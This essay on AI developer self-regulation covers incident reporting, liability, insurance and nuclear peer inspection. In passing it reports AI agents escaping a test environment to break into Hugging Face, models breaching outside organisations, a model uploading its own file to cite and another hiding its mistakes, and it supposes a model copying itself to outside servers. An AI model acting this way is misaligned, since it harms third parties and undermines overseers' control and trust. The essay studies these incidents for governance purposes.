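# Self-regulation by AI developers, and duties tiered by developer size and hazard

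## What self-regulation is and which developers and hazards are at issue

Under self-regulation, the firms in an industry, or an association of them, write the rules for the industry's conduct and do most of the enforcing. Lawyers, stockbrokers, advertisers and nuclear plant operators have worked under some version of it. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also work under a version of it, since they wrote many of the safety rules they follow. Lawmakers have to decide how much self-regulation to leave in place, and whether a small developer, or one whose systems can do little damage, should have the same duties as the largest.

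Self-regulation takes many forms. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, an encyclopedia entry on the law and economics of the subject, classifies them by their autonomy from government and their legal force. Autonomy is highest when a firm or group makes rules for itself alone, and lowest when a minister or an independent authority must approve them. Legal force ranges from standards that a firm may freely ignore, through norms that a group backs by shunning offenders, to rules that courts enforce. Autonomy and legal force can vary independently, since a trade body with no government involvement may still bind its members by contract.

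### One duty in six forms

The forms differ, for example, in whom a developer must tell about a serious safety incident, how soon, and what happens if it doesn't. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed one such incident, an attack by its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision). According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, the agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to complete a task they had been given.

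The form of self-regulation with the least public involvement is a policy that one firm writes for itself. OpenAI published one on 16 September 2026, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and the company's own safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to make it public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the timetable: six business days for cases that are ready to publish, twelve for those that need a little more work, and no fixed date for complex ones, which include cases where OpenAI may have to notify an outside party. The most serious incidents will probably fall into this last group. The six-day and twelve-day limits are targets, and OpenAI alone decides what happens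 when it misses one.

An industry code is written by a group of firms rather than a single one. The main group in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information with one another. The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this sharing from incident reporting, which means formally notifying a public authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum's account of the agreement mentions no inspector or penalty. A member that hid an incident from the others would risk little beyond its standing among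 them. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements, but the brief describes none of them, so outsiders have to take its word.

With outside audits, someone other than the firm checks whether it keeps its commitments. The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments by leading developers, uses such audits. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the accord for letting each firm choose its own auditor without a government licence, though a firm can also choose a lenient one. An auditor of incident reporting would compare the firm's internal records with the reports it had sent out. That could expose an event that staff knew about but never reported, provided the code's definition of an incident covered it. The Cato Institute suggests that punishment could come from the Federal Trade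 Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which might act against a firm for breaking a public promise.

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body, usually supervised by a government agency, that makes and enforces binding rules for its members. For example, it would write one reporting rule for every member, send its own inspectors, and fine or expel firms that broke the rule. American stockbrokers have long had such a body. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) reports that the National Association of Securities Dealers inspected 45 per cent of its members in 1968, whereas the government's Securities and Exchange Commission inspected only 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside the association in 1969. These figures don't measure how thorough the inspections were. AI developers had no such body in the autumn of 2026. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and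 Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies were planning a safety standards body for the end of the year or early 2027, but without government oversight.

Braithwaite proposes enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes rules fitted to its circumstances and a public authority approves them or sends them back as too weak, after hearing from citizens' groups and other interested parties. For incident reporting, a developer would draft its own definition of a serious incident and its own deadlines for reporting one. Once the authority had approved these rules, breaking them would be an offence. A compliance group inside the firm would do the day-to-day checking, and government inspectors would mainly audit that group's independence and toughness, partly by counting how many offenders the firm had disciplined. If management overruled the group, the group's director would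 have to tell the authority or face criminal liability. Firms too small to afford a compliance group would stay under ordinary government inspection.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a little like this, because the firm wrote it around specific regulatory obligations, including incident response. It fully fits the description only where an authority must approve such a document and can punish the firm for breaching it.

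Under direct government rules, the law defines the incident and sets the deadline, an agency checks compliance, and the agency or a court imposes the penalty. Much still depends on the definition. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that California officials put the Hugging Face break-in below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI wants mandatory reports to cover near misses and events during training and internal use. The Frontier Model Forum wants narrow definitions, with near misses reported voluntarily, because it thinks broad ones would overwhelm officials with trivial reports and make firms wary of sharing early warnings. The worry about volume is reasonable, but a definition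 is too narrow if it misses the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI itself called "an unprecedented cyber incident."

Real arrangements often mix the forms. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI's agents had filled a German wiki site, an event that fits neither category well.

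### Four kinds of developer

Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the firms that train models near the limit of current capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The word "could" is deliberate because many of the proposed precautions have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. Regulators therefore need an early indicator of which models might be dangerous, and the usual candidate is training compute.

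Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, as it processes text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb, for models that use all their parameters on every token, is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

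Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 17 trillion tokens (1.7 × 10^13) takes about 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would need nearly four months. Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is a rough guide to danger. Anderljung and colleagues propose it as an initial filter, and concede that good data and better algorithms can also produce a leading model.

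Large closed frontier firms, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their most capable models on servers they control. Customers send requests to those servers, so the firm can log their use, block a user, or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. These firms also have the revenue to pay for safety staff and lawyers.

A laboratory with little revenue may be just as near the frontier, because investors can finance a huge training run long before the laboratory sells anything. MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* explains that California and New York use both computing power and revenue to tell large developers from small ones. This kind of laboratory would look large by computing power but small by revenue.

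Open-weight developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish their models' trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download, run and modify. Outside researchers can study such a model closely, and small businesses can build on it cheaply. But each copy runs on somebody else's machine, so the developer cannot watch how people use it, call it back, or stop a user from training away its safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues give three reasons for targeted regulation: this spread of models, abilities that appear unexpectedly, and the difficulty of controlling a model once it is in wide use.

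Some firms modify models made by others, often by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. This can change the model's behaviour a lot while using a tiny fraction of the compute of the original training run. In its AI law, SB 205, Colorado's legislature also treated a firm as a developer if it intentionally and substantially modified a system. The concern, MultiState notes, is that a modification can introduce risks of discrimination that the original maker did not create.

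### Three kinds of hazard

One simple way to sort the hazards is by who wanted the harmful act. Nobody wants the harm a faulty product causes. The system does the job it was sold for, but does it badly, as when a medical chatbot gives the wrong dose or a hiring tool marks down applicants of one race. Often the customer suffers the harm, or at least notices it, and can complain, sue or buy elsewhere. That pressure is weaker when the harm falls on a third party, such as the rejected applicant.

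In misuse, a user intends harm and the model helps cause it. Anderljung and colleagues give examples such as a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, and one that can hack well enough to cause a catastrophe. The customer may be satisfied with the product, and the victims are strangers to both the customer and the developer, so market pressure does little to protect them.

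The remaining hazard is a system that takes steps neither its developer nor its user permitted. The Hugging Face break-in is the best-known case, though most are much smaller. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an OpenAI test of October 2025 in which a model had to cite publicly available data. It could not find what it needed, so it uploaded its own file to a public hosting service and tried to cite that. This hazard can overlap with that of a faulty product. A model that hides its mistakes from a user, as in another case OpenAI has published, is both a defective product and a system that disobeys its developer.

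Reporting matters most for this hazard, because the developer's own logs may hold the only record. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a similar point in October 2026 when he proposed an international pilot for incident reports. He said that information about the safety of frontier models now comes from the companies that build them. Those companies have not always volunteered it. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties had reported them, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, and company officials knew about the wiki episode and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

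### The standard arguments

The case for self-regulation starts with expertise. People inside an industry know its practices and what is feasible, so they can write and apply rules at a lower cost than an outside agency, and Ogus adds that the industry then usually pays for the work instead of the taxpayer. Braithwaite describes an Australian drug plant around 1980 whose American parent company sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year and warned the plant in advance. Company inspectors also had methods that officials lacked. One quality manager slipped understrength samples into his own laboratory's work to test whether the staff would catch them. Braithwaite drew this evidence from interviews and visits at the more reputable companies, so it shows what a willing firm can do. Private bodies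 can also amend their rules faster than a legislature can, because their procedures are less formal, which matters a good deal when the technology changes every few months. And a firm can fit its rules to its own plant or model, whereas a single national standard would be too strict for some firms and too lax for others.

The first objection to self-regulation is that companies may not be willing to do it well. Braithwaite himself held that they may be more capable than government of regulating their conduct without being more willing. He argued that a voluntary programme will stop violations that cost the company money, and some that cost it nothing, but that managers will commonly ignore advice that carries a lasting cost. The conflict of interest also affects the rules. Ogus reviews studies in which professional bodies used "quality" standards to keep out competitors and hold up prices,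 and he quotes the economist John Kay's remark that "with self-regulation, regulatory capture is there from the outset", where capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees. Sanctions tend to be weak because the people who impose them are colleagues of the offender. In the studies of advertising that Ogus cites, the industry's bodies became aggressive only when they saw a threat of government intervention. Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, called self-regulation an important first step for frontier AI but judged it unlikely to be enough. Self-regulation is also open to free riders, firms that benefit from the industry's good name, or from the light regulation it brings, without paying for the precautions behind it. Every firm gains if the public trusts the industry, but each can save money by cutting corners, and a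 voluntary association has little power over a member that does so and none over a firm that never joined.

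## What AI developers stand to lose from the harm they cause

An AI developer might be willing to regulate itself because an accident would hurt it too. If its model caused a disaster, the developer could face lawsuits, lose customers and investors, and prompt new laws against it. These losses are its stake in avoiding harm. If that stake is large enough, the argument goes, the developer will take precautions even if nobody requires them.

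The prospect of loss will make a developer careful only if several conditions hold. The firm has to bear some of the loss itself. Its managers need a rough idea of how likely an accident is and how much a precaution would help, and they have to care about a loss that may be years away. The firm has to be able to spend money on safety while its rivals spend theirs on better models. And where one firm's accident would damage the whole industry, each firm needs some reason to think the others will be careful too.

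### Two worked examples

The basic calculation is short. A firm that wants to make money buys a precaution when

cost of the precaution < fall in the chance of an accident × loss the firm would bear

For society, the last term should be the total loss, whoever suffers it. Most of the difference between that and the firm's own loss is an externality, meaning harm to people other than the firm and its customers that the firm does not pay for. American courts make a similar comparison when they decide whether somebody was negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 ruling that a tugboat without a working radio receiver had breached its duty of care. Tugboats commonly went without one at the time, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo.

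Suppose that spending $30 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year, so the precaution is worth taking. But a developer with only $2 billion of assets can't lose more than that. The precaution would save it an average of just $10 million a year, so it doesn't take it. The spending would make financial sense for the developer only if it had more than $6 billion to lose. Such a firm is called judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause, and liability therefore deters it too little.

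In the second example the firms can afford the loss, but they share it. Five developers would each lose $4 billion from an accident at any one of them, because customers would desert the whole industry or the government would clamp down on all of it. The precaution costs the same and works as well as before. A firm that buys it saves itself $20 million a year for $30 million, so it declines. Yet its precaution would also have saved each of the other four $20 million. If all five buy it, each saves $100 million. (This adds up the five small probabilities, which overstates the saving slightly.) The yearly result for any one firm, after paying for its own precaution, looks like this:

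| | The other four take the precaution | The other four do not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm takes it | $70 million gain | $10 million loss |
| This firm does not | $80 million gain | No change |

All five firms would sign a pact, since $70 million each is better than nothing. But once they had signed, any one could make an extra $10 million by cheating, so a shared stake gives firms a reason to form a pact but not to keep it. A penalty of more than $10 million would remove the incentive to cheat if cheats were certain to pay it. If inspectors caught only one cheat in four, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million. The insurance and cybersecurity scholars Schwarcz and Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, caps financial penalties at $1 million a violation.

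Even a pact that every firm keeps protects the industry's money before it protects outsiders. Suppose the same reduction in risk cost each firm $120 million instead of $30 million. One firm's precaution would save the five firms $100 million in total, less than its cost, so they would leave it out of the pact. If the accident also did $10 billion of damage to outsiders, the precaution would prevent another $50 million of harm a year, which would make it worthwhile for society as a whole.

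These figures are invented. Nobody has measured the chance of a large AI accident or how much a given precaution lowers it, so a real developer makes this calculation using guesses.

### Which harms come back to the developer

How much of the loss a firm bears depends a lot on who gets hurt. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that hurt a firm's own customers, which he calls product accidents, from those that hurt third parties. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, an AI insurance start-up, though he says it did not fund the article.) The market already gives firms a reason to protect their customers, even where the courts do little, but their incentive to protect third parties depends much more on liability.

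Developers' self-interest therefore works best against faulty products. A chatbot that invents facts annoys the people who pay for it, and a developer that fixes the problem will win customers from its competitors. The exceptions are mostly harms the customer can't see. Trout mentions firms' collection and use of personal data, and chatbots that slowly reinforce a user's delusions. A business that installs an AI system throughout its operations may also struggle to foresee what will go wrong.

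When a customer misuses a model, he gets what he wanted from it, so what the developer stands to lose depends largely on whether a court would hold it responsible for someone else's crime. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators who fail to secure their plants remain liable for harm done by third parties, and they argue for a similar rule for AI. Without one, the developer would have little to fear except bad publicity. Open-weight developers probably have the least to lose, because many of their users pay them nothing and a victim may never learn which model the attacker downloaded.

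AI systems can also cause harm by acting without permission. Trout gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Nobody has bought the model, so there are no customers to complain. To win a lawsuit, a victim would have to find out whose model did it and prove that in court. If victims can do so only half the time, the developer's expected loss from lawsuits falls by half. A secretive developer can reduce that loss further by keeping poor records, which is another reason incident reporting matters.

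A contributor to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, writes that developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable AI, while third parties who had no choice bear most of the risk. He is unusually optimistic about liability and wants it at the centre of AI governance, but he says it cannot by itself produce enough safety research, because that research is a public good. When one firm pays to develop a technique, its rivals can copy it. The second worked example describes the same problem with reputation instead of knowledge.

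### Which developers could pay

The largest developers have a lot to lose in court. Trout asks which developers could survive an unexpected bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for a single company. He finds it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft would fail to pay. The start-ups were less able to pay when he assessed them in mid-2025. The French developer Mistral had annualised revenue of roughly $30 million, and Canada's Cohere had about $100 million. Many of such companies' assets, such as their algorithms, brand and employees' knowledge, are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising more money, if their investors had remained confident in them.

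He concludes that judgment-proofness isn't the main problem for the biggest firms, and says this surprised him because he had previously argued that it was. His point has since become stronger for at least one of them, OpenAI. He valued it at $300 billion, but by September 2026 it was seeking new funds at about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. However, a valuation isn't cash, and it could collapse after the same accident that made the company liable.

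The conclusion also depends on the $20 billion figure, which Trout chose because insurers could cover it. The worst accidents could cost far more. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* considers a system that kills a million people. Even at $1 million a death, the damages would come to $1 trillion, close to the $1.1 trillion that Trout gives as the total surplus of American property and casualty insurers. Nearly every developer is judgment-proof against a loss of that size, meaning it could not pay the damages. A firm already heading for bankruptcy has no financial reason to care whether the harm is twice as large. The article proposes punitive damages, which make a defendant pay more than the victim lost. These would help only if courts awarded them for smaller accidents, while the firm still had money.

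Much smaller harms can exceed what a laboratory with little revenue, or a small firm that modifies other people's models, is able to pay. A ten-person company that fine-tunes a powerful model may be able to do nearly as much damage as the original developer while having almost nothing to lose in court. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence that firms with few assets take less care.

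A government rescue would further reduce what a developer stands to lose. If a developer became so important to the economy or the armed forces that no government would let it fail, taxpayers would bear part of the loss. They also pay when the state sends emergency services or helps the victims. Trout thinks a rescue is becoming more likely for AI developers, though he notes that a government angry enough to punish the industry is less likely to bail it out.

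### Racing, optimism and short memories

A firm with a great deal to lose may still neglect safety if it fears something else more. In Trout's account, the leading developers' greater fear is losing the race. A start-up that loses billions of dollars a year has to keep impressing its investors, and better reliability helps because customers notice it. Work to prevent a catastrophe that may never happen doesn't impress investors, at least not before the next funding round.

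Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. A bankrupt firm loses its future profits as well as its current assets, so fear of bankruptcy can make it more careful than the simple calculation suggests. This holds if an accident is the most likely cause of bankruptcy. If poor sales are the more likely cause, the firm will spend less on precautions and end up less careful than the calculation suggests. Trout argues that the AI start-ups mostly fear bankruptcy from poor sales.

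His direct evidence is weaker than his theoretical argument. He points to press reports that developers hurried their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and to OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on how to control future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but researchers asked about an important problem will often say it deserves more attention. None of this evidence shows how much the companies spend on safety, or whether they would spend more if they had more to lose. The developers have also accepted some delays, including pauses in training after the incidents of 2026.

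Trout suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much the same even if OpenAI and xAI, Musk's AI company, had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of an accident. He thinks the leaders of these firms believe that whoever wins the AI race will decide humanity's future. This is only an intuition, but a plausible one. If Trout is right, a larger loss in the formula would change their decisions less than an economist might expect.

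The people making the calculation may also get the odds wrong. Founders tend to be optimists, and venture capital rewards them for taking big risks. The firm willing to build the most powerful system fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who has most overvalued the prize. Firms learn quickly from small, frequent accidents, but they can't learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened. Managers also usually hold a post for only a few years, so they may reasonably expect the disaster to happen after they have left.

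Even developers who care only about the public can release a dangerous system by mistake. If five such developers each have a 10 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 41 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and Trout treats it as a separate reason for developers to check one another's decisions.

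### Did the break-ins of 2026 cost rivals too?

The idea of a shared stake comes largely from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American industry, and operators began to inspect one another's plants. After Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to do similar damage to AI developers.

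The break-ins of 2026 were a small test of this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google have also disclosed break-ins. Because so many of the leading firms were involved, it is hard to tell how much of the harm to each firm came from the others' accidents rather than its own.

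Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry as covering the industry, and an inquiry of this kind takes up lawyers' and executives' time even at a firm with a clean record. But Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure can't have started it but may have made it more serious.

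Voters had turned against AI by the time of the midterm elections in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which would hurt every developer that needs computing power. However, the poll asked about AI and data centres together, and people object to data centres because of electricity prices and water use, so it is weak evidence of how many voters had the break-ins in mind.

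The bills before Congress give somewhat better evidence, because several of them deal with hacking by AI agents. The law firm expects the new Congress to focus on cybersecurity partly because of the recent breaches. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would let victims sue the developers and operators of agents over hacking incidents. Other proposals would affect careful and careless firms alike. For example, a bill introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. But some of the pressure to regulate predates the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to require audits and incident reports from frontier developers, dates from June, a month before the attack. In mid-November these were all still proposals, and they faced a Congress and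 a White House controlled by different parties.

So the break-in has probably caused rivals some political trouble, and could cause them much more if the bills pass. There is no sign yet of a loss like the $4 billion each in the example, let alone of what happened to Japan's nuclear operators. Even OpenAI doesn't seem to have suffered much with investors. In September it was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March, before the break-in. It might have asked for more without the incident, but another developer could easily conclude that it can afford a break-in of this size.

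The two liability bills would improve incentives by putting more of the cost on the firm whose agent did the hacking. A firm can't free ride on others when it bears a cost alone. Spreading the loss across the industry creates a weaker incentive, as the nuclear industry's experience before Three Mile Island shows. Trout notes that since 1975, American law has required all nuclear operators to help pay for a major accident at any plant once the first layer of insurance runs out. Each operator therefore had a direct financial interest in the others' safety, but they didn't build an effective oversight body until after Three Mile Island. Trout suspects this was partly because they owed nothing until an accident had happened.

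### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could bring that payment forward. An insured developer pays a premium every year, and pays less if the insurer thinks it is careful. A manager who ignores a disaster that might happen in ten years will still notice this year's premium. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, compares the idea to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer building. Dattani and Kvist are co-founders of AIUC, and all three writers have a commercial interest in the proposal.

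The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, points out that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. A firm that nobody can sue doesn't need insurance. The firms that most need catastrophe cover also won't choose to buy it, since bankruptcy already protects them from the largest claims and overconfident managers think they won't need it.

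Trout therefore wants to make insurance compulsory, but only for the few developers at the frontier and for named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy would have to cover attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure, which insurers normally exclude. The developer could not use a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because the risk would stay within the company.

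In the first worked example, a fair premium for $2 billion of cover is $20 million a year when the chance of the accident is 1 per cent, and $10 million when it is 0.5 per cent. The precaution would therefore save the developer $10 million in premiums. It would also cut expected losses by $10 million on the developer's own $2 billion, which is still at risk because the accident costs $10 billion. The total saving of $20 million is less than the $30 million the precaution costs. The cover would have to exceed $4 billion for the savings to outweigh that cost.

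The insurer would have to use its other powers to make up the difference. It can inspect the developer, pay for safety research, or refuse to cover a firm that won't take a particular precaution. Where the law requires insurance, refusal could stop the firm from operating, a penalty far larger than the $10 million a firm could gain by cheating in the second example.

Finding an insurer would be difficult. From conversations with the industry, Trout thinks a few insurers might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars, at 6 to 10 per cent of the sum insured each year. He expects the market to fail beyond about $500 million. He would prefer the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Because they would share its losses and vote for its board, they would have a reason to watch one another, and they would get back any surplus. Trout says nearly all the best-known cases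 of insurers improving safety involved mutuals. If the developers refused to form one, the government could force insurers to provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

A mutual would make the pact in the second example much harder to leave. But the developers would still own it, and it would have a financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders only as far as the law made it compensate them. Under a negligence rule, a mutual could even hold safety back. Courts often judge a firm against the usual practice of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping that practice undemanding. For certain catastrophes, Trout favours strict liability, under which the developer pays whether or not it was careless.

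### The record of cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, doubt that any of this would work, because insurers have already tried something similar with computer security. Trout sets out their main objections. Cyber insurers found it hard to tell which clients had good security, and based much of their pricing on easily checked facts such as a company's size and industry. Attackers also kept changing their methods. Insurers sometimes reduced their losses by limiting the client's liability instead of the harm, for example by hiring lawyers who kept damaging information about a breach hidden.

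The pricing objection is central because, in the worked example, the discount exists only if the insurer can tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.5 per cent risk. If it can't, both developers pay the same premium, even though the careful one has spent $30 million to reduce its risk. Insurance could then make matters worse, because a firm whose losses are insured has less reason to avoid them. Using lawyers to hide information would be especially damaging in AI, where the developer's own records may be the only evidence of what a system did.

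Trout concedes that pricing will be hard, but says a government agency would face the same difficulty because most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. He thinks crude prices could still help. A premium that rises with the scale of a developer's operations makes it more expensive to release products too widely and too fast, even if it doesn't make each product safer. Insurers can also demand specific precautions without knowing the exact risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) a normal part of business.

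Trout also points out that cyber insurers have coped with large attacks. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet American insurers paid out only 32.4 per cent of their cyber premiums that year. This shows that they charged enough overall, but not that their clients became safer. Trout accepts that it is also weak evidence that they priced individual clients accurately. The insurers also protected themselves with low limits and long lists of exclusions, which his scheme would forbid.

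Evidence from pollution supports his proposal more. The studies he cites found that insured firms did better on rare, expensive accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, though insurance against small, frequent leaks has sometimes made firms less careful or helped only slightly. But an inspector can check a tank for corrosion, and engineers know how tanks fail. Three Mile Island had a specialist insurer when it melted down, though nobody knows how many accidents that insurer had prevented elsewhere. Even an AIUC employee, replying to Schwarcz and Wolff for the Institute for Law & AI, left open whether insurers will spread good safety practices or just help their clients avoid liability.

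## Peer inspection in nuclear power and aviation

After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators needed a pact on precautions that members would keep, which the five developers in the worked example lacked. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends inspectors, including some from other companies' plants, to every American reactor site. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin the owners of the best. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member since INPO was founded.

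### How an INPO inspection works

According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), INPO and the utilities first write performance objectives together. These objectives often go beyond federal rules, and they describe good results without telling a plant how to achieve them.

A team then visits the plant and watches operators and maintenance crews at work. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reported that visits came about every 17 months. In 2007 INPO had about 300 permanent staff. Utilities lent it about a third of its technical staff, typically for 18 to 24 months, and in 2006 they also sent more than 600 people on short assignments. Someone who runs a control room elsewhere can recognise a sloppy one, and may take good ideas back to their own plant. Members' dues cover most of the cost, and INPO's budget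 for 2007 was $81.6 million.

At the end of the visit, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO gives the plant a numerical rating. In the 1980s the worst rating was 5. The utility may not pass the report to outsiders. INPO kept the ratings from the public, but Rees describes a yearly meeting at which its president showed the assembled chief executives every utility's ratings, so executives with bad plants had to face their peers.

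If a utility doesn't improve, INPO's chief executive raises the matter with the utility's chief executive, and then with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership, though it had never done so by 2007. Suspension would make it harder for the utility to buy insurance, mainly from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual through which the utilities insure their plants against damage and long shutdowns. NEIL's members let it read INPO's reports, and it looks for problems that could make a plant uninsurable. But harm to a plant's neighbours is covered by separate liability insurance, so NEIL has only an indirect interest in preventing it.

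INPO has no legal authority, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can fine their owners or shut them down. Under the procedures that GAO examined, the NRC's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's reports and check that the utility had told the NRC about any serious safety problem in them. The inspectors could not keep copies or use the reports as grounds for enforcement. These limits are meant to encourage candour, since plant staff would probably tell INPO's visitors less if every admission could lead to a fine.

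### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

The hardest test of INPO's powers came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. The fullest account is a confidential letter by INPO's president, Zack Pate, which the utility's president forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

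In December 1984 INPO's inspectors had found that performance was declining, and had told the chief executive that supervisors were unwilling to confront or correct their staff. They returned a year later, sooner than normal, and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", sent a special letter when the managers became defensive, and met him privately in April 1986. In October 1986 the inspectors saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4, but the NRC closed the plant five months later.

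Six engineers from General Electric, rather than the inspectors, discovered how bad things were. The utility had hired them to work alongside its operators and make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to the utility's managers without success, and then went to the NRC. INPO learned the details only in December 1987, after Pate insisted on seeing the utility's interview records. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights, a worker asleep on a table under a coat, and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

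INPO was much tougher after the shutdown. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the utility's board that the recovery plan would not fix the problems at head office. INPO rated the plant 5 again in September. In a January 1988 letter, Pate blamed senior managers for an episode he called "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and he asked the utility to show the letter to NEIL, the NRC and the plant's co-owners. Austin resigned on 3 February, after INPO's criticisms became public, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

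INPO helped to bring down the negligent management, but only after more than two years of private warnings had failed. By then the reactors were idle, the shutdown had reportedly cost the utility $58 million, and the confidential letter was in the newspapers. The NRC, unlike INPO, could stop the plant from earning money, but its milder measures had failed too. Its records show a $200,000 penalty in June 1986 for operators' errors and complacency, and its chairman had met the chief executive privately that November.

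Pate and the NRC also disagreed about the remedy. The NRC wanted stronger independent checks on the plant, but Pate thought the utility was adding too many monitors from outside the normal chain of command, and that they would undermine its managers. He suspected that the operators had behaved worse because they resented the General Electric engineers. He may have been right, but it was those engineers who exposed the operators' behavior.

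### How much credit INPO deserves

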